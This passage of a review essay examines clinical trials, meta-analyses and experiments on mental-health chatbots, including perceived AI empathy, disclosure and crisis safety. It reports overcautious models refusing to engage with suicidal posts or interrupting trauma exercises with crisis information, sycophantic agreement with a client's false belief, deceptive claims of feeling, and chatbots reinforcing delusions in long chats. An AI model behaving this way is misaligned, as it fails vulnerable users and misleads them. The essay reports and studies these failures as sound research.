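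Makers of other chatbots also can't cite the result as evidence that their own products work. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the Dartmouth team's warning that companion chatbots may be highly engaging, but nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms.

### Chatbots compared with workbooks and ChatGPT

The company Limbic funded a six-week trial of its app, Limbic Care, and its staff helped run the trial. The participants were 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression who were not in therapy. Of these, 322 received the app, which uses an LLM to guide people through CBT exercises, and 218 received the same exercises in a PDF workbook.

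App users spent an average of 61 minutes on the material and workbook users spent 16, but the two groups improved about equally. Depression scores fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook, while anxiety scores fell by 2.7 and 3.5. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

Much of the improvement in both groups probably came from something other than the app or the workbook. For example, people may have joined the trial at a bad time and would have improved anyway. It is also possible that the app and the workbook worked equally well, but it is hard to believe that 16 minutes of reading over six weeks did much for anyone. Without an untreated group, there is no way to tell. The result does show that time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of benefit, although companies like to report it.

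Limbic's researchers drew a more hopeful conclusion from the app's "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and then recommends an exercise. People who completed more of these sessions had larger falls in anxiety. But only 30% of app users chose to complete any, which suggests that they were more motivated than the rest. The researchers found no difference in anxiety or depression between these users and people who had read at least some of the workbook, though the app users reported a larger improvement in daily functioning.

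In the Czech study *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults and analysed data from 147. They asked 44 of the 147 to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards a goal. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires, and got access to ChatMind afterwards.

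ChatMind users improved by 2.7 points more on the PHQ-9 than people who only filled in questionnaires (*d* = 0.47), and ChatGPT users by 2.5 points more (*d* = 0.44). Kuta and colleagues note that patients generally notice only differences of about 3.3 points or more. Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Participants knew which group they were in and most were keen on AI, so expectations may explain part of the benefit.

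The two chatbots performed almost identically, which weakens the case for specialised ones. However, only 92 people completed the final questionnaire, too few to show that the two are equally effective. For depression, the plausible range runs from a moderate advantage for ChatMind (0.46) to a moderate advantage for ChatGPT (0.39). In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people finished all nine conversations, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. The researchers had some reason to hope ChatMind would do better, because they recruited partly through an app owned by its parent company.

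If the finding holds up, ChatGPT may help mildly unhappy people as much as an app designed for therapy. But both groups had been told to spend time on their problems three times a week, and writing in a diary might have helped them as much as either chatbot. Kuta and colleagues had no diary group to test this. They also excluded anyone under psychiatric treatment, so they could not tell how ChatGPT affects people who are more seriously ill.

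Some chatbots may make people happier without treating an illness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish, whose chatbot suggests activities such as complimenting someone. The trial compared students who used the app with others on a waitlist, 486 in all, at three American institutions. After six weeks the app users reported more positive feelings (*d* = 0.33), and over the trial their loneliness fell faster. Their depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly compared with the waitlist. Most had no disorder to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Cachia and Zhao work for the company behind the app and sit on its board, and a third researcher owns shares in it.

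### Chatbots compared with people

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a study by Limbic's team that compared LLMs with licensed therapists. The team had 227 people talk to a standard LLM, to the same LLM with Limbic's clinical software added, or to a CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts for skill in CBT without knowing who or what had conducted the session. The LLMs with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists, and 43% higher on average than the LLMs without it.

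This is good evidence that an LLM can conduct a session that experts consider skilful, but it does not show that patients recover. According to Emora Health's summary for parents, each participant had one text-only session, and only six therapists took part. A therapist who normally works face to face over months may do worse than usual in a single text session with a stranger. Six therapists are also too few to represent the profession.

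Rollwage and colleagues looked at recovery separately, among 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the clinical software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But nobody assigned people to use it more or less, so the difference may reflect other differences between the groups. Some users were also seeing a therapist in Britain's National Health Service, and the researchers did not compare the chatbot's recovery rate with a therapist's.

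Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared symptoms after treatment by a chatbot and by people in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*. They divided 90 young adults in China into three equal groups. One group had eight hours of text conversation with a chatbot over four weeks, and another had the same amount with trained undergraduates who pretended to be a chatbot. The third group got no treatment. Anxiety fell by 1.9 points with the chatbot and 3.6 with the students, but in the main analysis neither group did significantly better than the untreated one. When the researchers left out the three people who had quit, only the group treated by students did significantly better than the untreated group.

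With 30 people in each group, Huang and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the trial began in 2024. Still, participants rated the benefit of talking to the students at 64 out of 75, compared with 54 for the chatbot, even though both groups believed they were talking to a machine. The students therefore seem to have been better at the conversation itself.

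The Swedish trial used newer models and trained therapists, most of them psychology students about to qualify. An LLM drafted the feedback for half of the 176 people who received it, and a licensed psychologist checked every message but changed none. People with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety than people with human feedback, an effect size of 0.10. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept AI feedback as no worse than human feedback if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points. They could not, because the data were compatible with a disadvantage of up to 5.9 points. They had planned to recruit 480 people but stopped at 263.

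In a further analysis, the probability that the difference was too small to matter was 79%, with a 17% chance that AI feedback was meaningfully worse and a 4% chance that it was meaningfully better. However, people who received no feedback did just as well, so human and AI feedback may have been similar because neither added much. Occasional written comments on someone's exercises are also a small part of a therapist's work, and the trial does not show whether a chatbot could do the rest.

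### Combining the trials

Most trials of chatbots are small, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses, which average the effects and give more weight to the more precise trials. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reports that Zhong and colleagues (2024) combined 18 trials. Two analyses from 2026 are *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*. In the table, positive numbers are in the chatbot's favour, and the brackets give the range of effects compatible with the data.

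| Analysis | Trials and participants | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 18 trials, 3,477 people | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 trials, 2,220 people | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not covered |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 trials, 1,301 people for depression; 8 trials, 1,161 people for anxiety | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

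An effect of 0.26 means that the average chatbot user did better than about 60% of the comparison group. This effect is much smaller than Therabot's, partly because only seven of Zhong and colleagues' 18 trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list or no treatment. Several of the others gave the comparison group something to read, so the estimate is a more believable measure of what the chatbot itself adds. But most of the trials tested older chatbots with prewritten replies, so the estimate may not apply to LLMs.

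Results vary so much between trials that their average can mislead. The 11-trial analysis implies that a new trial under similar conditions could plausibly show anything from a very large benefit (1.50) to a moderate harm (0.58). Leaving out the first trial of Woebot, a two-week study of college students, removes much of this variation. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts that trial's effect on depression at about 0.44, compared with students who received only information. The trial found no significant difference in anxiety.

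Chatbots appear to help less with anxiety in general. This may be because treating fear often requires people to face what frightens them, while chatbots tend to comfort them. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs on scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients revisit a frightening memory until it frightens them less. In the most severe scenarios, three of the models scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness because they calmed the patient mid-exercise or interrupted with crisis information. Other LLMs did the scoring, and no real patients took part, so the explanation remains a guess. It also can't explain the results for older chatbots, whose makers wrote the replies in advance.

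### How long the benefit lasts

Suhas and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. This could mean that the benefit fades, or that the comparison group catches up as people recover on their own. But only two of the 18 trials appear to have followed people for that long, so this is weak evidence that the benefit disappears. The LLM trials do not show whether the benefit lasts three months, because follow-up ended at eight weeks for Therabot and three weeks for ChatMind.

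The argument from access depends heavily on whether the benefit lasts. In the invented population of 1,000 people with depression, 20% of those without treatment improved. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 would raise that to about 28%. About 250 of the 300 people in therapy could then switch to the chatbot before the population was worse off overall. If the effect has gone after three months, any switching has left the population worse off by then. Temporary relief may still be worth having, particularly for someone waiting to see a therapist.

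The people who most need treatment are also missing from much of this research. Limbic excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and Hlynsson and colleagues excluded those with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* argues that makers should either show that chatbots work across a broader range of disorders or present them as tools for specific, limited problems. The second option fits the evidence better and is roughly what Frances recommends. Researchers understandably don't want to endanger anyone, but companies cannot use results from studies with these exclusions to justify offering the same software to everybody.

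### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether a chatbot can replace a therapist, researchers would need to randomly assign people with diagnosed depression to one or the other. They should add a group that uses a workbook, to learn whether the conversation contributes anything, and a group that waits as long as local patients normally do. Every group should have the same emergency cover, so that help from the safety staff isn't credited to the chatbot. Interviewers who don't know which treatment each participant received should assess the participants, because people who enjoy using a chatbot may overrate their own recovery.

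Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of ruling out a disadvantage of 0.2 standard deviations if the treatments are in fact equal. If a third drop out, researchers would have to enrol nearly 600 per group, or about 2,400 across the four groups. They should follow people for a year and record how many got worse, how many went on to see a therapist and how many gave up looking for one. Someone other than the chatbot's maker should pay for the trial.

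Another obstacle, besides cost, is that companies replace their models within months, so the chatbot could be obsolete before the results came out. The researchers could keep the original version running and test each new one against it in a shorter trial. But Suhas and colleagues cite a review in which only 16% of studies of LLM chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with half of the studies of rule-based chatbots.

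If patients in a trial were doing as well after a year with a chatbot as with a therapist, people who judge treatments by their results would have a strong case for offering the chatbot to similar patients instead. If the chatbot worked better than a waiting list but no better than a workbook, a health service would have little reason to pay for it, even though its users might feel better.

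## Whether it matters to users that no person is there

When a trial compares a chatbot with a therapist, the two groups of clients read different words and also hold different beliefs about the source of those words. Psychologists have separated these two differences in shorter experiments. In some, people rate replies from AI and from humans without knowing which is which. In others, everyone reads a reply from AI, but the experimenters tell half of them that a person wrote it. Most of these experiments involve a single reply to a single message, so they measure first impressions rather than the effects of treatment.

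### Rating replies without knowing the author

People tend to prefer AI replies when they don't know who wrote them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Raters who did not know who had written each reply scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher on a 5-point compassion scale and preferred them 74% of the time.

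Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, asked 13 experts, most of them psychologists, to respond to 18 scenes from couple therapy. The experts knew they were competing with ChatGPT and had a month to write. They voted for the best human reply to each scene, while the researchers picked ChatGPT's best. The 830 Americans who read the chosen replies could hardly tell the two apart. They recognised a therapist's reply 56% of the time and one of ChatGPT's 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also rated ChatGPT's replies slightly higher, at 27.7 compared with 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35 that covered empathy and suitability for therapy.

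Length probably explains some of this. ChatGPT's replies were almost twice as long as the therapists', and in a small study, Muthukumar (2025), *Empathy AI in healthcare*, found that raters usually judged longer replies more compassionate. LLMs also reliably follow a formula. According to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, one sequence of moves, including validating a feeling and paraphrasing it, fits 83% to 90% of LLM replies, while people's replies vary more. Someone who reads one reply cannot notice the formula, but someone who confides in a chatbot every night for months probably will. A therapist may also have good reasons to say little, and the raters were judging sympathy for somebody else's troubles. These experiments could therefore exaggerate how well AI would compare over a course of therapy.

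### Changing only the label

In 2024, Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or from a human, labelled, truthfully or not, as written by AI or a human. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed that AI had written the reply. When the labels were true, the two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

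*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, all using AI-written replies. In the first study, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply that supposedly came from either an AI or another participant. Those who thought another participant had written the reply found it more empathic (*d* = 0.34), which means the average person in the AI-label group gave a lower rating than about 63% of the human-label group. Zhao (2025) repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project at Stanford. The difference was somewhat larger (*d* = 0.47), but both groups rated the reply above 8 out of 10 on average.

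The label's negative effect was largest for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Zhao found no significant reduction in how well participants felt understood. People apparently accept that software can recognise a feeling but are less willing to believe that it is moved by one. Montemayor and colleagues drew roughly the same distinction on philosophical grounds.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, dispute how common this penalty is. They asked outside raters to judge advice for a friend facing a break-up. Among 641 people, the AI label had no statistically significant effect on ratings. Among another 500, who saw a reminder of the label on every page, it lowered ratings of overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21).

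Their results look more like a small penalty than none. In the first experiment, participants rated advice labelled as AI lower on average than advice labelled as human in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.22 points out of 5. Nearly a third of the original participants were excluded because they could not correctly recall their instructions, so the label may have made little impression on the others too. The participants were also rating advice meant for someone else, whereas Rubin's had just described something from their own lives and may have cared more about whether anyone felt for them.

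Believing that a therapist is an AI can reverse people's preferences. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, reports a study of 84 graduate students in clinical psychology who preferred ChatGPT's therapy transcripts to those of real therapists when they did not know the source. When the researchers labelled the transcripts, the students preferred those labelled as human, whether the labels were true or swapped. But the students read only six transcripts, and people training to be therapists may be especially reluctant to prefer a machine.

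By contrast, Ovsyannikova's raters still preferred the AI replies when they knew who had written each one, although the AI's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 points to 0.38. So an AI label usually makes a reply seem less empathic, but often not by enough to cancel the advantage of its wording.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Outside experiments, people usually choose whom to ask. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human and an AI, both honestly labelled. Across four studies, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the replies they got from AI higher.

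In the last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives for which they wanted an empathetic response. They chose a human to respond to 58% of them, but then rated the AI replies as more empathetic by about a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale. This comparison is rough, because people may have saved different sorts of problem for a human. The human replies also came from strangers recruited online, and a friend might have done much better.

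Participants thought AI had put more effort into its replies than humans had. This complicates the argument that attention matters because the giver sacrifices something to provide it. As the argument predicts, people felt more cared for when a reply seemed effortful. But they judged effort from the text, and LLMs produce effortful-looking text without sacrificing anything. Wenger and colleagues suspect that some participants answered as if the AI were a person.

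It is less clear why people choose humans and then prefer what the machine writes. Desmond Ong, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, says that empathy between people builds a relationship they can turn to later. That is a good reason to confide in a friend, but it does not explain why people choose a stranger who will write to them only once. Habit or a general distrust of AI may explain more.

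Wenger's participants did not have to be ill or in crisis. Festor and colleagues suggest that people in acute need, such as patients in palliative care, may be more reluctant to accept artificial empathy. But such people may instead be more willing to accept it, since *The algorithmic patient* notes that some people find it easier to disclose sensitive matters to a machine that cannot judge them. The Therabot trial offers indirect evidence, since its participants knew they were using software and still improved more than people on the waiting list. Believing that a person is there is therefore not necessary for improvement, though the trial cannot show whether participants would have improved more if they had believed it.

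### What an alliance score measures

Researchers usually measure the therapeutic alliance between a user and a chatbot with questionnaires borrowed from human therapy. The short form of the best-known one, the Working Alliance Inventory, has 12 statements about goals, tasks and the bond. A client rates, for example, how often she feels that she and her therapist respect each other. Researchers can adapt it by replacing the therapist's name with the chatbot's. Other questionnaires leave out mutual feeling and have users report whether they trust the app to guide them towards their goals.

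The statements about goals and tasks still mostly make sense after this change, because a user can find an exercise sensible whatever produced it. The statements about the bond are more problematic, because "We respect each other" is a claim about two parties and only one of them answers the questionnaire.

Zhao's replication shows that people can report a strong mutual bond with someone who does not exist. An LLM wrote every reply, but some participants thought another participant had written to them. Participants rated their "mutual" warmth, energy and trust with whoever had replied, from 0 to 100. Those who thought it was another participant gave an average of 78. Those who thought it was an AI gave an average of 70, although few people would say on reflection that a chatbot feels warmly towards them.

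Users can also form such a bond with a chatbot that doesn't use an LLM. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes an interview study that followed users of Woebot and Wysa over time. Eighteen of the 24 said they had formed a bond with the chatbot, and they connected it with feeling understood and validated. Both programs used prewritten lines, so the interviews are good evidence that people grow attached to very simple software, but the sample is too small to show how common this is.

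Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, object that exchanges with chatbots lack reciprocity, vulnerability and accountability. Therapy with a person is lopsided too, because the therapist does not discuss his own marriage when the client discusses hers. But the client normally has someone who can be troubled by what she says and has to answer for what happens next, which a chatbot's user may not have.

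A one-sided bond might still help people recover. In human therapy, clients who report a stronger alliance tend to do better, though this may be partly because people who are recovering think well of their therapists. Researchers could test the bond's effect directly with a chatbot by giving everyone the same exercises but randomly assigning half of them to a version without warm language. If the people with the warm version recovered faster, the feeling of a bond would be helping them even though nobody returned it.

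### When "I understand" deceives

Telling users that they are typing to a machine does not remove every false impression. *To chat or bot to chat* describes the "ELIZA effect" as a tendency to ascribe human traits to computers even when we may know they lack them. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was. But a person can be moved by a machine without being deceived by it, because deception requires a false belief. A user who reads "I understand" might form any of several beliefs.

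| What the user may take "I understand" to mean | Whether it is true | What may happen if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has grasped what she wrote | Often, and she can partly check by reading the rest of the reply | She gets poor advice or has to explain again |
| The chatbot feels something like what she feels | Probably not | She takes comfort in sympathy that nobody has |
| Someone now knows about her situation and will act if it gets worse | Only if the company has arranged for this | She may not tell anyone else |

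Weizenbaum himself proposed a test for understanding in the weakest of these senses. According to *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, he thought a program had to draw valid conclusions from what someone told it, not just keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not do this, but a current LLM often can. If a user says their sister has not answered for two days, the LLM may point out that she could be travelling and that two days is a short silence. By Weizenbaum's early definition, then, a chatbot that says "I understand" is sometimes telling the truth.

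If empathy needs emotion, a chatbot that writes "I feel your pain" is making a false claim about feeling, but it may not mislead many people. Callers on hold do not imagine that a recorded voice is sorry to keep them waiting. A chatbot is more convincing than a recording, though, because its expressions of sympathy fit the details of what the user said. Companies could easily avoid the problem by having it write "that sounds painful" instead.

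A user can know that no person typed the reply and still believe that someone will act on what she writes, which is the more dangerous belief. She may reasonably assume that a company offering support at night watches for people in danger. One way to judge whether a misleading phrase matters is to ask what she would have done had she known the truth. If she would have rung her sister, the false impression kept her from seeking help. A notice that nobody reads these messages would protect her better than one saying "I am an AI", which she already knew.

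### Therapeutic misconception and disclosure

In research ethics, a "therapeutic misconception" is a medical trial participant's mistaken belief that the researchers chose each procedure for their personal benefit. Bélisle-Pipon and Khawaja, in *Chatbots and Us*, apply the term to chatbots and worry that users with this misconception will put off seeking professional help while their condition gets worse. They distinguish it from a "relationship misconception", the belief that a chatbot returns the user's affection. Their example is CarynAI, a voice chatbot modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie, whose customers paid $1 a minute to talk to it.

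Bélisle-Pipon and Khawaja say that a chatbot cannot provide the safe and trusting environment that therapy needs. Colby would have disagreed, and if a chatbot does relieve depression, a user is right to believe that it is treating hers. But the danger that Bélisle-Pipon and Khawaja describe remains even if the chatbot helps. A ChatGPT user may believe that someone has tested it as a treatment, and a user of a purpose-built app may believe that a clinician follows her progress, as staff did in the Therabot trial. Either belief could be false and lead someone to delay getting other help.

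Correcting these beliefs respects the user, and some laws now require companies to say when a user is talking to AI. Correcting them may also make the chatbot less comforting. Rubin's and Zhao's studies of first impressions suggest a modest loss in perceived empathy, but neither measured whether people recovered. That loss may shrink with time. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* reports that in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's research, people who felt more positive about AI marked its replies down less.

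Rubin and colleagues found that participants rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic and supportive when they suspected AI had helped with it. Zhao found no significant effect of this kind, though with far fewer people. A text-based service that passes off an LLM's replies as a therapist's is lying to its clients, and if Rubin's result is right, it will also lose much of the benefit once they become suspicious.

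If a chatbot worked only when users believed it was a person, someone who cared only about symptoms might accept the deception. But the chatbot's use could not be justified by users' informed choice, because they would not know what they were choosing.

### The comparison with placebos

Doctors have a similar problem with placebos, which are pills without an active drug. A doctor who passes one off as medicine may help the patient, but only by deceiving her. An open-label placebo seems to avoid the deception, because the doctor says the pill contains no drug but may help anyway. In a 2010 trial led by Ted Kaptchuk of Harvard, people with irritable bowel syndrome who knowingly took placebos reported more relief than people who took nothing. Sceptics reply that these patients knew which group they were in and had heard an encouraging explanation, so they may have reported the improvement they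 expected. The same doubt applies to every trial that compares chatbot users with people on a waiting list.

A chatbot's sympathy resembles an open-label placebo if it comforts a user who knows there is no feeling behind it. The comparison doesn't fit the chatbot's exercises, because learning to test a frightening belief is useful whether or not anybody cared about the user. Even for sympathy the comparison is imperfect, since a placebo usually comes from a doctor, whose attention may be part of what helps, and a person alone with ChatGPT has no doctor.

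In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth, suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. If users don't know they are talking to a machine, this is the familiar objection to lying, but if the machine is openly labelled, the objection needs another reason. Thornton may have one, since he told the Association for Psychological Science that people with good human empathy available would probably turn to AI less. That supports providing more human help, but it is a much weaker argument for refusing a chatbot to someone who has no such help.

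### Which findings would trouble each view

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* reports the claim that patients must sense real and appropriate feeling in a carer to get the medical benefits of empathy. Part of the case for human carers depends on this claim, which a long trial could refute. If patients who knew they were using a machine felt as well cared for as patients with therapists, and recovered as well, anyone who defends human care by its effects would have to concede part of their argument.

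People who judge a therapy chatbot by its results and by whether users chose it should worry that it might help only those who believe a person is there. To test this, researchers could give all participants the same chatbot for two months and tell half of them that a therapist was writing, provided everyone had agreed beforehand to join a study that might mislead them. If only the misled half recovered, no company could offer the treatment honestly and expect it to work.

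People who want a named person to be accountable for the machine would learn most from an experiment comparing "an AI wrote this" with "an AI wrote this, and a nurse reads every conversation". Users might feel safer with the nurse and say more. But if they hid suicidal thoughts from her, supervision would make it harder to find the people it is supposed to protect. Someone would still have to be accountable for the harm, but reading every conversation would seem a bad way to meet that responsibility.

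These experiments cannot settle Weizenbaum's argument from principle, because they measure what happens to patients, and he would have objected to machine therapy even if it cured them. *The algorithmic patient* warns of a "Turing Trap", in which people judge machine therapy by whether it matches the outputs of human therapy, such as fewer symptoms and satisfied clients. A defender of Weizenbaum can dismiss any favourable trial on the ground that it measures only such outputs.

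The same defender then cannot cite the AI penalty as support. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy does not lose its value because the child fails to recognise it as genuine. If so, neither the value nor the genuineness of a chatbot's sympathy depends on whether raters mark it down.

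## How chatbots fail people in crisis or losing touch with reality

The experiments on empathy mostly used everyday troubles. To study how chatbots treat people who are suicidal or delusional, researchers usually have clinicians read transcripts, or they send chatbots scripted messages and score the replies. These methods show what chatbots write, but they provide much less evidence about what happens to the people who read it.

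### Fifteen violations of therapists' ethics codes

In a Brown University study, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked whether an LLM instructed to practise CBT would also follow the profession's ethics codes. Seven peer counsellors trained in CBT spent 18 months writing such instructions, testing them on themselves in 110 sessions and meeting weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. The researchers also had an LLM reply in the counsellor's place in 27 published sessions between clients and human peer counsellors. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the results, and the team identified 15 kinds of violation in five groups.

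| Group | Kinds of violation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | 2 | A client from the Global South was sad about having hurt their mother by breaking rules. The LLM replied that nobody else's words or actions define a person's worth. |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | 4 | A client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The LLM dwelt on how heavy a burden this was and never questioned the belief. |
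| Deceptive empathy | 2 | A client was working hard to avoid thinking about their mother's death. The LLM wrote, "Oh, dear friend. I see you." |
| Unfair discrimination | 3 | A counsellor's messages about an abuser often set off a content warning if the abuser was a woman, but not if the abuser was a man. |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | 4 | A client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed. The LLM said it could not help, suggested talking to someone else and gave no crisis line. |

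The replies about the father and to the lonely client would be poor no matter who wrote them. Other violations depend on a disputed standard. Iftikhar and colleagues hold that a chatbot deceives its user whenever it refers to itself, because it has no self. "I understand" is then always a violation, even if the chatbot has understood what the client wrote.

The Brown study does not show how often each violation occurs, and the counsellors were looking for faults. It also did not compare the LLMs with people, although human counsellors had already replied in the same 27 sessions. People make some of these mistakes too. The psychologists whom Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) interviewed for *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* named bias, distraction, burnout and excessive reassurance among the risks of ordinary therapy. So the study shows that LLMs can break professional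 rules despite careful instructions, but not that they do so more often than people. It also tested old models, namely GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

### Why conversations go wrong

The reply about the father is sycophantic. A CBT therapist would have asked the client what made her think he wished that, and what else might explain his behaviour. Sympathising with the belief makes it seem more justified.

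Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, tested how chatbots respond as a user becomes more upset. They based characters on 298 dialogues about ethically awkward situations and had an LLM play each one. The characters began mildly confused, then blamed other people and finally refused to reconsider. Mainstream chatbots stayed polite but failed more often as the characters became more upset. They misjudged the characters' feelings, moralised rigidly, or sympathised so much that they stopped objecting to bad behaviour. The researchers designed the characters to provoke failures, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of them.

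In a long conversation, the software may cut or summarise the oldest messages, and an LLM can use only the text that the software passes to it. If a user mentioned a suicide attempt three weeks ago, the model may no longer have that information. Keeping every message is also risky, because each reply depends on what came before. A chatbot that has treated its user as a prophet for 300 messages is likely to continue doing so.

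Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations to measure how the length of a chat affects a chatbot's replies. They collected chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm from using chatbots, and divided the logs into 589 extracts of up to 20 messages. They gave newer models each extract, ending at one of the user's messages, and had another LLM judge the reply. When they put 350 earlier messages before the extract, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Length still had an effect after they controlled for how often the original chatbot had already behaved badly, so imitation of earlier replies cannot fully explain it. Safety tests that send one message in a new chat will therefore tend to make a chatbot look safer than it is for its heaviest users.

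### When caution gets in the way

Companies train LLMs to refuse dangerous requests, and a person who confides suicidal thoughts may use many of the same words as someone making such a request. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, sent eight LLMs about 3,200 social-media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the set of posts, Phi-4-mini, a small model, failed to engage with 21% to 28%, Llama 3.1 8B with 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o mini with 3% to 7%. Most of the others, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost always engaged. This kind of refusal therefore seems to be mainly a fault of small or older models.

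Even when a chatbot engages with someone in crisis, its reply can be poor. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, an LLM judge found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model. The main fault was inattention to what the person had written. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably improve their replies. Giving them a protocol that clinicians had helped write reduced both refusals and faults. Its steps were to acknowledge the distress, check whether the person was safe and help them find support. Any company could add such instructions cheaply, though nobody has shown that they help real users.

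Caution can also interfere with treatment. In a study by Suhas and colleagues, several models cut short trauma exercises. One patient was describing a past hostage-taking and had reached the moment when the sirens came. A therapist following the protocol would have asked what the gunman did next. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded with advice to obey the authorities at the scene and get away if possible. The LLM judges flagged 49 of this model's replies for treating a memory as a present emergency, and 274 replies from the four models for bringing crisis lines or emergency services into an exercise that did not call for them.

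Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare any model with a version that lacked it. Only two of the 274 replies came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a model can be cautious in general and still recognise a therapy exercise. A second experiment raises doubts about what they count as interference. They added a line about the client's distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 CBT exercises on subjects such as housework and sleep. Sonnet 4.6 inserted safety messages in 31% of its replies with the added line, compared with 0.7% without it. They treat this as a failure, but many therapists would want to ask about thoughts of self-harm before returning to the exercise.

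The paper has only six trauma scenarios at the highest severity, and it gives two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 on them, 0.72 and 0.33. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some models cannot tell a painful exercise from an emergency. That failure matters most if a clinic wants to use a chatbot for trauma treatment. For someone facing a traumatic memory alone at home, stopping the exercise may be safer.

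### How chatbots reply to suicidal statements

For *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, one of two widely cited tests from 2025, Moore, Grabb and colleagues sent GPT-4o and several Llama models ten messages that a psychiatrist had helped to write, two for each of five symptoms. The suicidal messages paired bad news with a request that would be harmless on its own, and a model had to connect the two. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately about 80% of the time. Unlike the Brown study, this one also tested humans, and 16 therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the messages across all five symptoms. The gap is meaningful, though ten messages are a small test.

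In the other test, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking each question 100 times. Experts had ranked the questions by risk. According to the summary in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), all three models declined to answer the most dangerous questions, and GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the safest. For the other questions, the models did not distinguish meaningfully between levels of risk.

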